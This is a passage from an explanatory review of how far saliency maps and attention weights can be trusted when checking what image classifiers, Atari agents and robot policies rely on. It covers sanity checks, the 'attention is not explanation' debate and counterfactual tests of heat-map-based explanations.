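Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network, and the last term is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the special case that includes only ordinary tasks.

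Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the maps from trained and random networks ought to differ. They chose ten ImageNet classes and split them into two groups of five, the first including espresso and banana and the second including baboon and payphone. Each test picture joined one image from each group in a random position, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. Given a picture of an espresso and a baboon, a trained network should use the espresso and ignore the baboon, while an untrained one should not rely on either image more than the other. They trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy, where guessing among five labels would give 20%. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but highlighted both images in the random one.

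Another experiment used pictures that contained both a digit and a simple shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each reached 99% accuracy, and the maps from both methods highlighted the object that network had to name. This test is closer to what a safety reviewer wants, because it compares two competent networks on the same picture.

Yona and Greenfeld presented example maps rather than similarity scores, and they did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM. Their results are also compatible with the original ones, because guided backpropagation can depend on the weights when an image contains several competing objects and still produce almost the same map of a bird whether or not the network is trained. For the warehouse robot, a hand among parcels would be a better picture for the weight test than a hand above an empty bin.

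### Object detectors

The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They randomised three detectors and drew maps for 15 photographs, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each method. They scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the random network's map still traced edges. The best possible score was 7.

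EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD512 scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with the two versions of guided backpropagation, whose maps had a checkerboard pattern that remained when the weights were random. EfficientDet-D0 did well partly because it contains no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so on this network it behaved like the plain gradient, which had passed the original tests.

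The paper's verdict is inconsistent. According to the results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to the conclusion, EfficientDet-D0 is the only detector to pass both tests. The researchers ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris, and no method failed it. The scores do support the narrower point that a developer can't assume a method will pass on their policy just because it passed on someone else's network.

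### Do the results apply to game-playing policies?

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, argued that the criticism of guided methods does not seem to apply to policies. They trained four kinds of agent on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest and found that guided backpropagation gave the best and most stable maps. But they did not randomise any weights, so their evidence is indirect.

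Much of the evidence for the maps is that they highlighted things that matter in the game, such as the ball, the fish and the submarine's oxygen bar. But these are distinct shapes on a fairly plain background, so an edge detector would highlight them too. The same doubt applies to the claim that a variant of Grad-CAM can reveal learning up to five times earlier than the score does. The evidence for that claim was clear maps from an agent that had played only 325 episodes and still chose most of its actions at random. Without a map from an untrained copy of the agent, we can't tell whether the highlights came from learning.

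Rosynski and colleagues' debugging experience is better evidence that their maps depended on something in the network. One agent scored over 3,000 points despite two programming errors. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates the value of a state, where the researchers found a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how two parts of the network merged. They don't show that guided backpropagation was needed to find these errors.

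The most persuasive case is a Seaquest agent that stayed at one depth and shot left and right. The maps had strong gradients on fish at that depth and hardly any on fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have outlined them all. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agent would cope badly if the fish moved differently, but they did not test this by changing the game.

Their results offer little support for Guided Grad-CAM, which they called very unstable. They also found no visible relationship between Grad-CAM's maps and the agent's actions. They had expected the map to emphasise a fish that the agent was chasing or avoiding, but it did not.

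Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran the weight test on policies, using 1,000 states from each of four games. They tested five perturbation methods and no gradient methods, so the dispute over guided backpropagation remained open. Most passed. The exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns what the network has detected into a value for each action. The method adds up changes across all the actions. When they made it count only the chosen action, its maps depended much more on the weights.

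### A necessary test, but a weak one

A method that fails the weight test on a policy cannot be used to check that policy, because its maps would look the same whatever the policy had learned. Passing is only weak evidence that a method works, since Huber and colleagues note that the tests only identify methods that don't work at all. A program that printed random noise without using the network would pass, because its maps would differ every time. Grad-CAM also passes, although its averaging step can put heat on regions that the network does not use.

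Their second experiment illustrates this. They covered a whole game frame, uncovered the pixels in order from hottest to coldest, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. When the cover was random noise, uncovering pixels in random order restored the preference faster than any of the methods on two of the four games, including methods that had passed the weight test. When the cover was black, the methods did better than random order. Changing how two of the methods altered the image improved their results with noise, but left them little better than random order with black.

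Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) reported in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the weight-randomisation test and measures of faithfulness rank explanation methods differently. They warned against using the test as the main reason to choose or reject a method. Designers can also modify a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient × input by comparing the gradients for all the labels and setting some pixels to zero.

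Later work tries to repair the test or relies on it less. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed one version that averages out noise by sampling and another that avoids similarity measures, which they consider biased. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test to complement other evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

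The main limitation of the weight test for a safety check is that it compares a trained network with one whose weights have been randomised. The warehouse developer has to distinguish between two competent policies, one that stops for hands and one that stops for orange gloves. A method could pass the weight test on both policies and still produce the same map for each.

Neither test involves a person interpreting the map, and a reviewer can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate map. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used counterfactual tests to check conclusions drawn from saliency maps about Atari agents.

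## Attention weights read as an explanation of what a policy uses

A heat map of attention weights leaves out the value vectors that the policy multiplies those weights by, so it shows only part of how the policy uses its input. The weights seem to avoid the problems of saliency methods because the policy computes and uses them in choosing its action, whereas Grad-CAM adds a calculation after training.

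### A weight without its value

In an attention layer, each position $i$ in the input has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The layer compares a query vector $q$ with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)} \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Suppose the warehouse camera's image has only two patches, a hand and a parcel, and each patch's value is a single number. The layer gives the hand a weight of 0.9 and the parcel a weight of 0.1. The hand's value is 0 and the parcel's is 5, so the output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the parcel. The heat map would still highlight the hand and reassure a reviewer.

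The hand still affects the output by taking up attention weight. If the hand left the bin, the parcel would get all the weight and the output would rise to 5. The developer can't predict that rise from the hand's weight alone or from its contribution of zero, and has to run the layer again without the hand.

Now suppose both patches have a value of 2. The output is 2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse, so two opposite heat maps correspond to the same action. Something similar can happen in a real network when earlier layers have copied the same information to several positions.

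Robotics researchers do use maps that leave out the values. *ATA* (2026) describes a method that takes the weights from one layer of a robot model, averages them over the heads, and computes them from queries and keys alone. The method then uses the map as a mask to suppress the parts of the image with low attention. (Some researchers also use the word "attention" for saliency scores added up over an object, which is a different quantity.)

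### The dispute over text classifiers

The best-known argument about attention as explanation concerned networks that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention was a faithful explanation, meaning that the words with high weights were responsible for the network's output. If those words were responsible, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

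Most of the networks Jain and Wallace tested used an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word also carries information about the surrounding words. These vectors serve as the values. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients using the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Attention weights therefore tracked importance, as measured by gradients, more closely when each vector held information about only one word.

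They then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. In a negative film review, the original heat map highlighted the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights 100 times changed the network's output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, one such set highlighted "was" instead of "waste". They found such weights for many texts in most datasets, and the difference from the originals was often close to the maximum possible.

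Hospital notes from patients with diabetes were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a lot, probably because a few words in the note are enough to identify the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately from the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights for each text individually, so they had not shown that any single network would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and that nobody had measured how much attention weights normally vary between training runs.

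"Attention is not not Explanation" reports four tests. One gave every word equal attention weight. On two sets of news articles this hardly lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), so those networks did not need attention and were poor test cases. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the network from eight random starting points, and attention on the diabetes notes without a positive diagnosis varied considerably between runs.

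They also trained a whole network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. It minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions of the new network $a$ and the original $b$, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second difference counts. This worked, though the weights could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, the new network's attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69, and its F1 score was 0.906 against the original's 0.902.

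The remaining test asked whether attention weights are useful to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word on its own and combines the results using weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
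| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The test measures which words are useful for the task, and the original attention weights clearly contain that information. But a safety reviewer needs to know which words the original network relied on, and the test doesn't measure this because it uses the weights in a different network.

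The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a faithful explanation, which matches the computation, from a plausible one, which only has to give a person a believable reason for the output. They think attention can provide plausible explanations, but they say their results should give pause to anyone who wants a single faithful one. A plausible explanation isn't enough for a safety check because it need not match the policy's computation.

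*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the imitation test, arguing that making the new network repeat the original's mistakes restricts what it can learn, and that a large difference in attention could mean the new network has found another good explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. How freely attention can change without changing the output therefore depends on the task, so results from text classifiers can't establish it for a robot.

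### Game-playing agents with attention built in

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an Atari agent whose attention is as informative as attention is ever likely to be. Its vision network turns each frame into a 27 by 20 grid, and four attention heads each reduce the grid to one weighted sum. All the visual information the agent uses must pass through those four sums. The agent's median score across 57 games was 407% of a human's, compared with 285% for a strong agent without this bottleneck.

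Unlike most researchers who draw attention maps, Mott and colleagues tested whether the dark regions mattered. They set every weight below a chosen fraction of the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and had the agent play with the altered weights. On four games, the agent performed no worse with cut-offs up to a tenth of the highest weight. This is good evidence that its score did not depend on the darkest regions, but it doesn't rule out the problem in the two-patch example. The parcel's weight there is a ninth of the hand's, which is above a one-tenth cut-off, so the parcel would still supply the whole output.

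The researchers also pasted a fish into frames of the game Seaquest, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, so the agent turned back and fired again. This counterfactual test shows that the agent responds to a fish in a new position. It also gives some support to the attention map, because the map and the behaviour changed together.

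In this design, each query has one part that matches what is in a grid cell and another that matches where the cell is. The researchers could calculate which part contributed more to a hot spot, which an ordinary heat map does not show. On the warehouse robot, this calculation could help expose a policy that attends to one corner of the bin regardless of what is there.

In Space Invaders, the agent attended to empty places on either side of its ship and dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues call these places trip wires. A reviewer who saw only a single frame might think the attention to empty space showed that the agent had learned a shortcut, and reject a sensible policy.

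When Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with blur-based saliency maps for Ms. Pac-Man, one head matched the region that affected the agent's choice of action and another matched the region that affected its value estimate. Averaging over heads would have mixed the two. They also caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision. Some more recent work on agents is less cautious. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats averaged attention weights as a sign that its agent selects the objects causally relevant to the task.

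### Attention in robot models

Vision-language-action models have many attention layers and no such bottleneck, yet researchers often interpret their attention maps the same way. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that background objects received little attention and takes this to demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Testing that claim requires changing the background and measuring what the robot does.

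In *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut the image patches given to the model CogACT from 256 to 45. They kept either the 45 with the most attention or 45 lower-ranked ones that excluded the very highest. On simulated drawer tasks, the model succeeded 77.3% of the time with the lower-ranked patches, more often than with the top 45 and 4.6 percentage points more than with all 256. On tasks that involved moving one object near another, the top 45 did better, by 80.0% to 73.8%. The patches with the most attention therefore helped on one kind of task and hurt performance on the other, and a reviewer could not tell from the attention weights which effect to expect.

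They also found that the ranking of patches changed less from layer to layer when the top patches were harmful. They suggest that the model had picked out a misleading feature early and never corrected this. The measure may partly reflect differences between kinds of task, but the finding is still a reason not to trust a map just because it is consistent across layers.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared attention maps with the effects of blocking attention in two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. The simulated tasks included ten long ones (LIBERO-10) and a set that tests spatial reasoning (LIBERO-Spatial). They recorded how often the brightest patch of the attention map was on the robot or a relevant object. Then they stopped the action tokens, the positions from which the model produces its movements, from attending to either the image or the text.

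| Measurement | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest patch on robot or relevant object, LIBERO-10 | 63% | 96% |
| Normal success, LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 58.0% |
| Success without attention to the image, LIBERO-10 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Normal success, LIBERO-Spatial | 98.5% | 75.5% |
| Success without attention to the image, LIBERO-Spatial | 0% | 44.0% |
| Success without attention to the text, LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 0% |

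OpenVLA's brightest patch was in a sensible place far more often than the other model's, but OpenVLA also failed far more often. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can perform poorly even when its brightest patch is often in a sensible place.

The maps also seemed to follow the instructions. When the task was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. But when Shi and colleagues replaced the object named in an instruction, the robot often behaved as it had before. A policy that had memorised a sequence of movements could produce the same shift in attention.

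Hiding parts of the image measured more directly what the models needed, although the result depended heavily on what covered the hidden part. Painting over the target object in the colour of the background lowered π0.5's average success by 76 percentage points. Painting it black lowered success by only 46 points, and pixelating it by 29, perhaps because both leave some trace of the object's shape. Blacking out the background lowered success by 25 points, so π0.5 did use the surroundings. *WorldGuide* studies a different model, but its claim of immunity needs a test of this kind.

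Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, turn masking into a score. They run the policy many times on the same camera image, each time blurring a random selection of patches, and record how far the predicted action moves. If $m_k$ is 1 for the patches left clear in run $k$ and 0 for the blurred ones, the map is

$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{a}_k - a^* \rVert^2 \, (1 - m_k)$$

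where $a^*$ is the action for the clear image, $\hat{a}_k$ is the action in run $k$, $N$ is the number of runs and $p$ is the chance that a patch stays clear. They then calculate what share of the top-scoring patches lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as walls and reflections. They report that this share predicts how well a policy copes with new conditions, and that their maps are more faithful than those of existing methods.

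A score based on changes in the action meets the needs of a safety check much better than attention weights do. Someone still has to decide beforehand which regions are irrelevant, and the score, like other maps, can't show whether the policy is using a hand or the orange glove on it.

### Many layers, and attention rollout

The table also shows that OpenVLA still succeeded 44% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial when its action tokens could not attend to the image. Shi and colleagues attribute this to image information that had already reached the text positions, where the action tokens picked it up. A map of attention from action tokens to image patches does not show that indirect route.

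*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces how information moves through a model by copying internal activations from one run into another and measuring the effect. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the word for the target object carried the object's identity in the early layers, and information about the object's location later spread across the text positions. After that, an attention weight on a word may reflect the use of information that came from the image.

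Attention rollout is meant to account for these indirect routes. Suppose that in the last layer, an action token gives a weight of 0.1 to the image patch with the hand and 0.9 to a word in the instruction. Suppose also that in the layer before, that word gave a weight of 0.8 to the hand's patch, and the patch attended only to itself. The last layer's map shows the hand at 0.1. Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results, which gives the hand 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

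For a whole network, rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{(l)}$ and multiplies the matrices together:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)} \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the connections that carry each position's vector past the attention step unchanged. Their weight of one half is chosen by convention rather than measured from the network.

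Rollout corrects for indirect routes but still leaves out the values, so a hand with a value of zero can appear bright in the map. It also ignores the processing between attention layers, and because it averages the heads, it would merge the two that Mott and colleagues found to have different functions. It doesn't remove patches that receive high weights for reasons unrelated to the task, either. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that some high-attention positions mainly keep the computation numerically stable, and that image networks can give high weights to patches with no meaningful content.

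For a robot model, blocking an attention route or hiding an object and then measuring the resulting action avoids most of these problems, because the network itself combines the weights, values and layers. Shi and colleagues caution that blocking attention shows only what a model needs under that intervention, and that the resulting failures differ from failures in new conditions that arise naturally.

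### Agreement with human gaze

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, did this for image classifiers, using eye-tracking recordings for photographs of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They treated the recordings as the correct answer and scored each heat map by its similarity to them. They did not train the networks on gaze, so any agreement arose without training for it.

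The score depends on how similarity is measured. For one type of network, the maps almost completely overlapped the areas where people looked, but the linear correlation between the two was close to zero. A developer could give opposite impressions depending on which number they reported.

Even if the measures agreed, they would show only how closely a heat map resembles a human gaze map. They don't test whether the network used the highlighted region, so an unfaithful heat map can score highly if it happens to match where people look. For example, Guided Grad-CAM could score well on a photograph of a bird even if the network's weights were random.

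Stefani and colleagues cite research in which aligning a vision model's internal representations with human concepts made it more robust in new conditions. This suggests that human-like processing may be valuable, but that research changed the model itself, and a similarity score between two pictures doesn't show that a model processes information as people do. A low score can also mislead, since people might not look at an empty space that an agent usefully monitors for objects entering it.

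## Atari agents whose heat maps suggested the wrong explanation

People often use an agent's heat maps to explain its strategy. Atrey and colleagues collected such explanations from published research on game-playing agents. They then tested three explanations, including a famous one, by changing what was happening in the game and checking whether the heat map changed as the explanation predicted.

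### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

The researchers examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, based on heat maps, in 11 of them. The maps came from gradients, attention weights, blurring or masking whole objects. All 46 claims treated a hot region as a sign of the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of these were among the 30 based on gradients or attention weights.

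Some of the claims would be hard to test. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) wrote that an agent playing Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Yang and colleagues (2018) wrote that a driving agent "celebrates in advance", because the heat on its map moved from the other cars to the counter showing how many it still had to pass. A testable version of the diver claim might be that the agent shoots at divers as often as at enemies.

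The three claims with further evidence were all about weaknesses, and the evidence supported each one. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added one pellet beside the path it had followed in training. The agent ignored it. They also suspected that a Space Invaders agent habitually shot from the left. When they turned the triangle of enemy ships upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may be more likely to publish suspicions that turn out to be right, but these cases show that visualisations can lead people to real faults.

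Later papers quote the figure of 7% (three of 46 claims), but it depends on how the claims are counted. Yang and colleagues supplied 17 of the 46. If papers are counted instead, two of the 11 reported further evidence. The list also leaves out the test in which Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest. The 7% measures how often researchers checked their explanations. It doesn't show how many explanations were correct, because an untested claim may still be true.

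### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game draws each frame from its internal state, which includes details such as the ball's position and the current score. The agent's network then uses the frame to rate the possible actions. Some saliency methods blur part of the frame after the game has drawn it. The game could never produce a frame with a smudged ball, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how the agent plays.

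Changing the state avoids this problem. If a researcher moves the ball, the game draws an ordinary frame with the ball in a new place. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, depending on what else changes with the pixels:

| Kind of change | Game state | Concept under study | Example in a game | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the frame | Blurring the hand in the camera image |
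| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry | Putting the hand in another part of the bin |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes too | Moving the player to a new position | Replacing the gloved hand with a bare one that is also holding a parcel |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a change that alters more than the researcher intended. In the warehouse example, a developer testing whether the glove mattered could not tell whether the glove or the parcel had changed the arm's behaviour. The same change can be fat-hand for one question and semantics-preserving for another, so the researcher has to decide on the concept first.

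The standard Atari emulator makes changes like these difficult because it runs the original games without an accessible description of their state. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt a few of the games so that a researcher can pause play, edit the state and resume. Atrey and colleagues used it for their experiments.

They also proposed a template for turning an impression from a heat map into a claim that an experiment could refute:

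$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In the warehouse example, $X$ could be the hand, $R$ the ability to detect a hand anywhere in the bin, and $B$ stopping the arm. The arrow marks a hypothesis, not a logical deduction. Writing it out turns "the policy looks at the hand" into a prediction about what the arm will do when the hand is somewhere else.

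### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A player who clears a whole column can send the ball through the gap, where it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and removes many bricks quickly. Researchers had often described agents as learning this strategy, known as tunnelling. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that their agent entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, when the location of the tunnel became salient.

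Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, a common actor-critic algorithm, and its map also showed strong heat around a gap in the bricks. In their template, the explanation was that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and so moves the paddle to hit the ball there. If so, the heat should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

The researchers slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The heat on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They then tried two mirror images, one reflecting only the bricks and the other reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle. In the second, the distances between objects stayed the same, but the heat around the tunnel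 was still not a mirror image of the original. The researchers concluded that the heat depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen.

This evidence consists of example pictures, with no measurements over many frames. Atrey and colleagues also tested only whether the heat followed the tunnel. They did not test whether the agent aimed at the tunnel, which is the behaviour that the template ends with.

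Foley and colleagues had already tested whether agents exploit tunnels, using two agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Both played well, and the second averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. For each brick in the wall, the researchers removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit. They ran 30 trials per brick and recorded how long the agent took to remove it. An agent that exploited tunnels should have finished them quickly anywhere on the board, but each agent kept hitting the ball to the same place whatever the layout. The less-trained agent hit it to the right side, and the other hit it to the centre column.

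Nikulin and colleagues (2019) had guessed at something similar from the attention maps of one of their agents, which they thought "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". Their guess was one of the 43 claims made without further evidence. A heat map could not have shown whether they were right, because it may highlight a tunnel both for an agent that aims for tunnels and for one that favours the spot where the tunnel happens to be.

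Behavioural tests can also show that an agent is better than expected. Foley and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agents had probably not encountered at the start of a game. The better-trained agent completed the level at least once from every angle except the horizontal ones, where the ball bounces from side to side forever and no player could score.

### The score in Amidar

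Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player walks along a grid of paths, earns points for covering each segment and has to avoid five enemies. The heat maps of Atrey and colleagues' Amidar agent usually highlighted the player, as expected, but they often highlighted the on-screen score just as strongly. Since the game unfolds the same way each time, the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along its route it was. Put into the template, the hypothesis is that the score is salient because the agent has learned to use it as a guide, and so follows similar paths in every game.

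The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They compared the agent's reward and the heat on the score with those from normal play, averaging over 50 samples and following each game for 1,000 time steps. The heat on the score hardly changed, but the agent earned less reward, usually because it died early. The size of the loss depended on how they had changed the score.

For each manipulation, Atrey and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

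| What happened to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and fell at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The largest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. According to the paper's main text, the object-masking correlations are statistically insignificant for all but one manipulation, but the p-values in its appendix show that all are significant except the one for the fixed score. This discrepancy makes little practical difference, because with 1,000 time steps even a very weak correlation can be significant. Some of the correlation may also come from the method, since the researchers set saliency to zero once an agent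 had died.

The heat map correctly suggested that the score mattered to the agent, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. A reviewer who asked why the agent needed to read its own score would have been asking about a real weakness. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or how badly a given change would affect it. Similarly, if a heat map highlighted a parcel counter in the corner of the warehouse camera's image, the developer would learn that the counter was worth testing, but not whether resetting it would make the arm pause for a moment or swing into someone's hand.

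### The distance to an enemy

The explanation in the third experiment sounds the most reassuring. Atrey and colleagues had the impression from the Amidar maps that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. That would suggest that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies.

They first checked whether the impression was correct. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, they recorded the distance from the player to each enemy and the saliency of that enemy. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. If closer enemies are hotter, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative:

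| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Object masking showed no consistent pattern, even in ordinary play. Enemy 4 was somewhat hotter when it was close, and enemy 3 was slightly cooler. (The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would not have the printed p-value of 0.35.) Moving the enemies had almost no effect.

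On the blurring maps, all five correlations in ordinary play were negative, so the impression that closer enemies were hotter was correct, though the relationship was weak. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship nearly vanished or reversed for four of the five. Something else that varied with distance, such as the player's position on the board, could have produced the original pattern.

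Enemy 1 is an exception that the paper does not discuss. It was salient more often than the others, so there was more data on it, and moving it closer did raise its saliency on the blurring maps. The correlation was only −0.126 but statistically significant. So "almost no dependence" is a fair summary, but the paper's statement that it found no correlation is a little too strong. The gradient map results don't help settle the question because every value for moved enemies, including the p-values, is exactly zero, which suggests that the measured saliency never varied.

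The flat results also have more than one explanation. The enemies in Amidar normally follow fixed loops. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) made them move by a simple rule, move at random or chase the player instead. When the enemies also started close to the player and the agent could not jump over them, the agent died quickly under every pattern except the one it had trained on. The researchers concluded that agents had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies "so much as memorize their observed paths".

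An agent that has memorised where enemies will be has little need to track their distance. If Atrey and colleagues' agent was like this, its maps may have been accurate and the explanation about avoiding enemies wrong. A reviewer who believed that explanation would still have approved an agent that could not cope when enemies moved differently.

### Should the heat map stay the same?

Atrey and colleagues assumed that when the meaning of a scene stays the same, a learned policy should respond in the same way, and that its saliency should therefore stay the same too. This is a reasonable description of a good policy, but real policies often don't behave this way. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which Atrey and Jensen co-authored, describes an Amidar agent that started a game with one path segment already filled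 in. Its reward fell by about a factor of ten, even though the change brought it slightly closer to finishing the level.

More recent agents have similar problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games those agents had trained on. Performance dropped sharply across several algorithms and network designs, which the researchers attribute to a consistent reliance on shortcuts.

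If a policy really does treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves. The Breakout result is therefore good evidence against the explanation that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, but it isn't evidence that the map misrepresented the network. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure the map and the behaviour of the same agent in the same changed scenes. Suppose the warehouse policy stops for a hand on the right of the bin, with heat on the hand, and the developer then tries a hand on the left:

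| Heat on the hand | What the arm does | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Remains | Stops | The policy detects hands on both sides |
| Remains | Keeps moving | The map is falsely reassuring |
| Disappears | Keeps moving | The policy depends on position, and the map reflects this |
| Disappears | Stops | The map missed what the policy used, or the arm stopped for another reason |

The developer could use the middle column alone to decide whether the arm is acceptable. The heat map helps explain the result and may suggest which scene to try next.

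### What "exploratory" allows

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools. A developer may use a map to form a hypothesis but should not treat the map as proof. The developer has to test the hypothesis with other evidence, preferably from an experiment on the environment.

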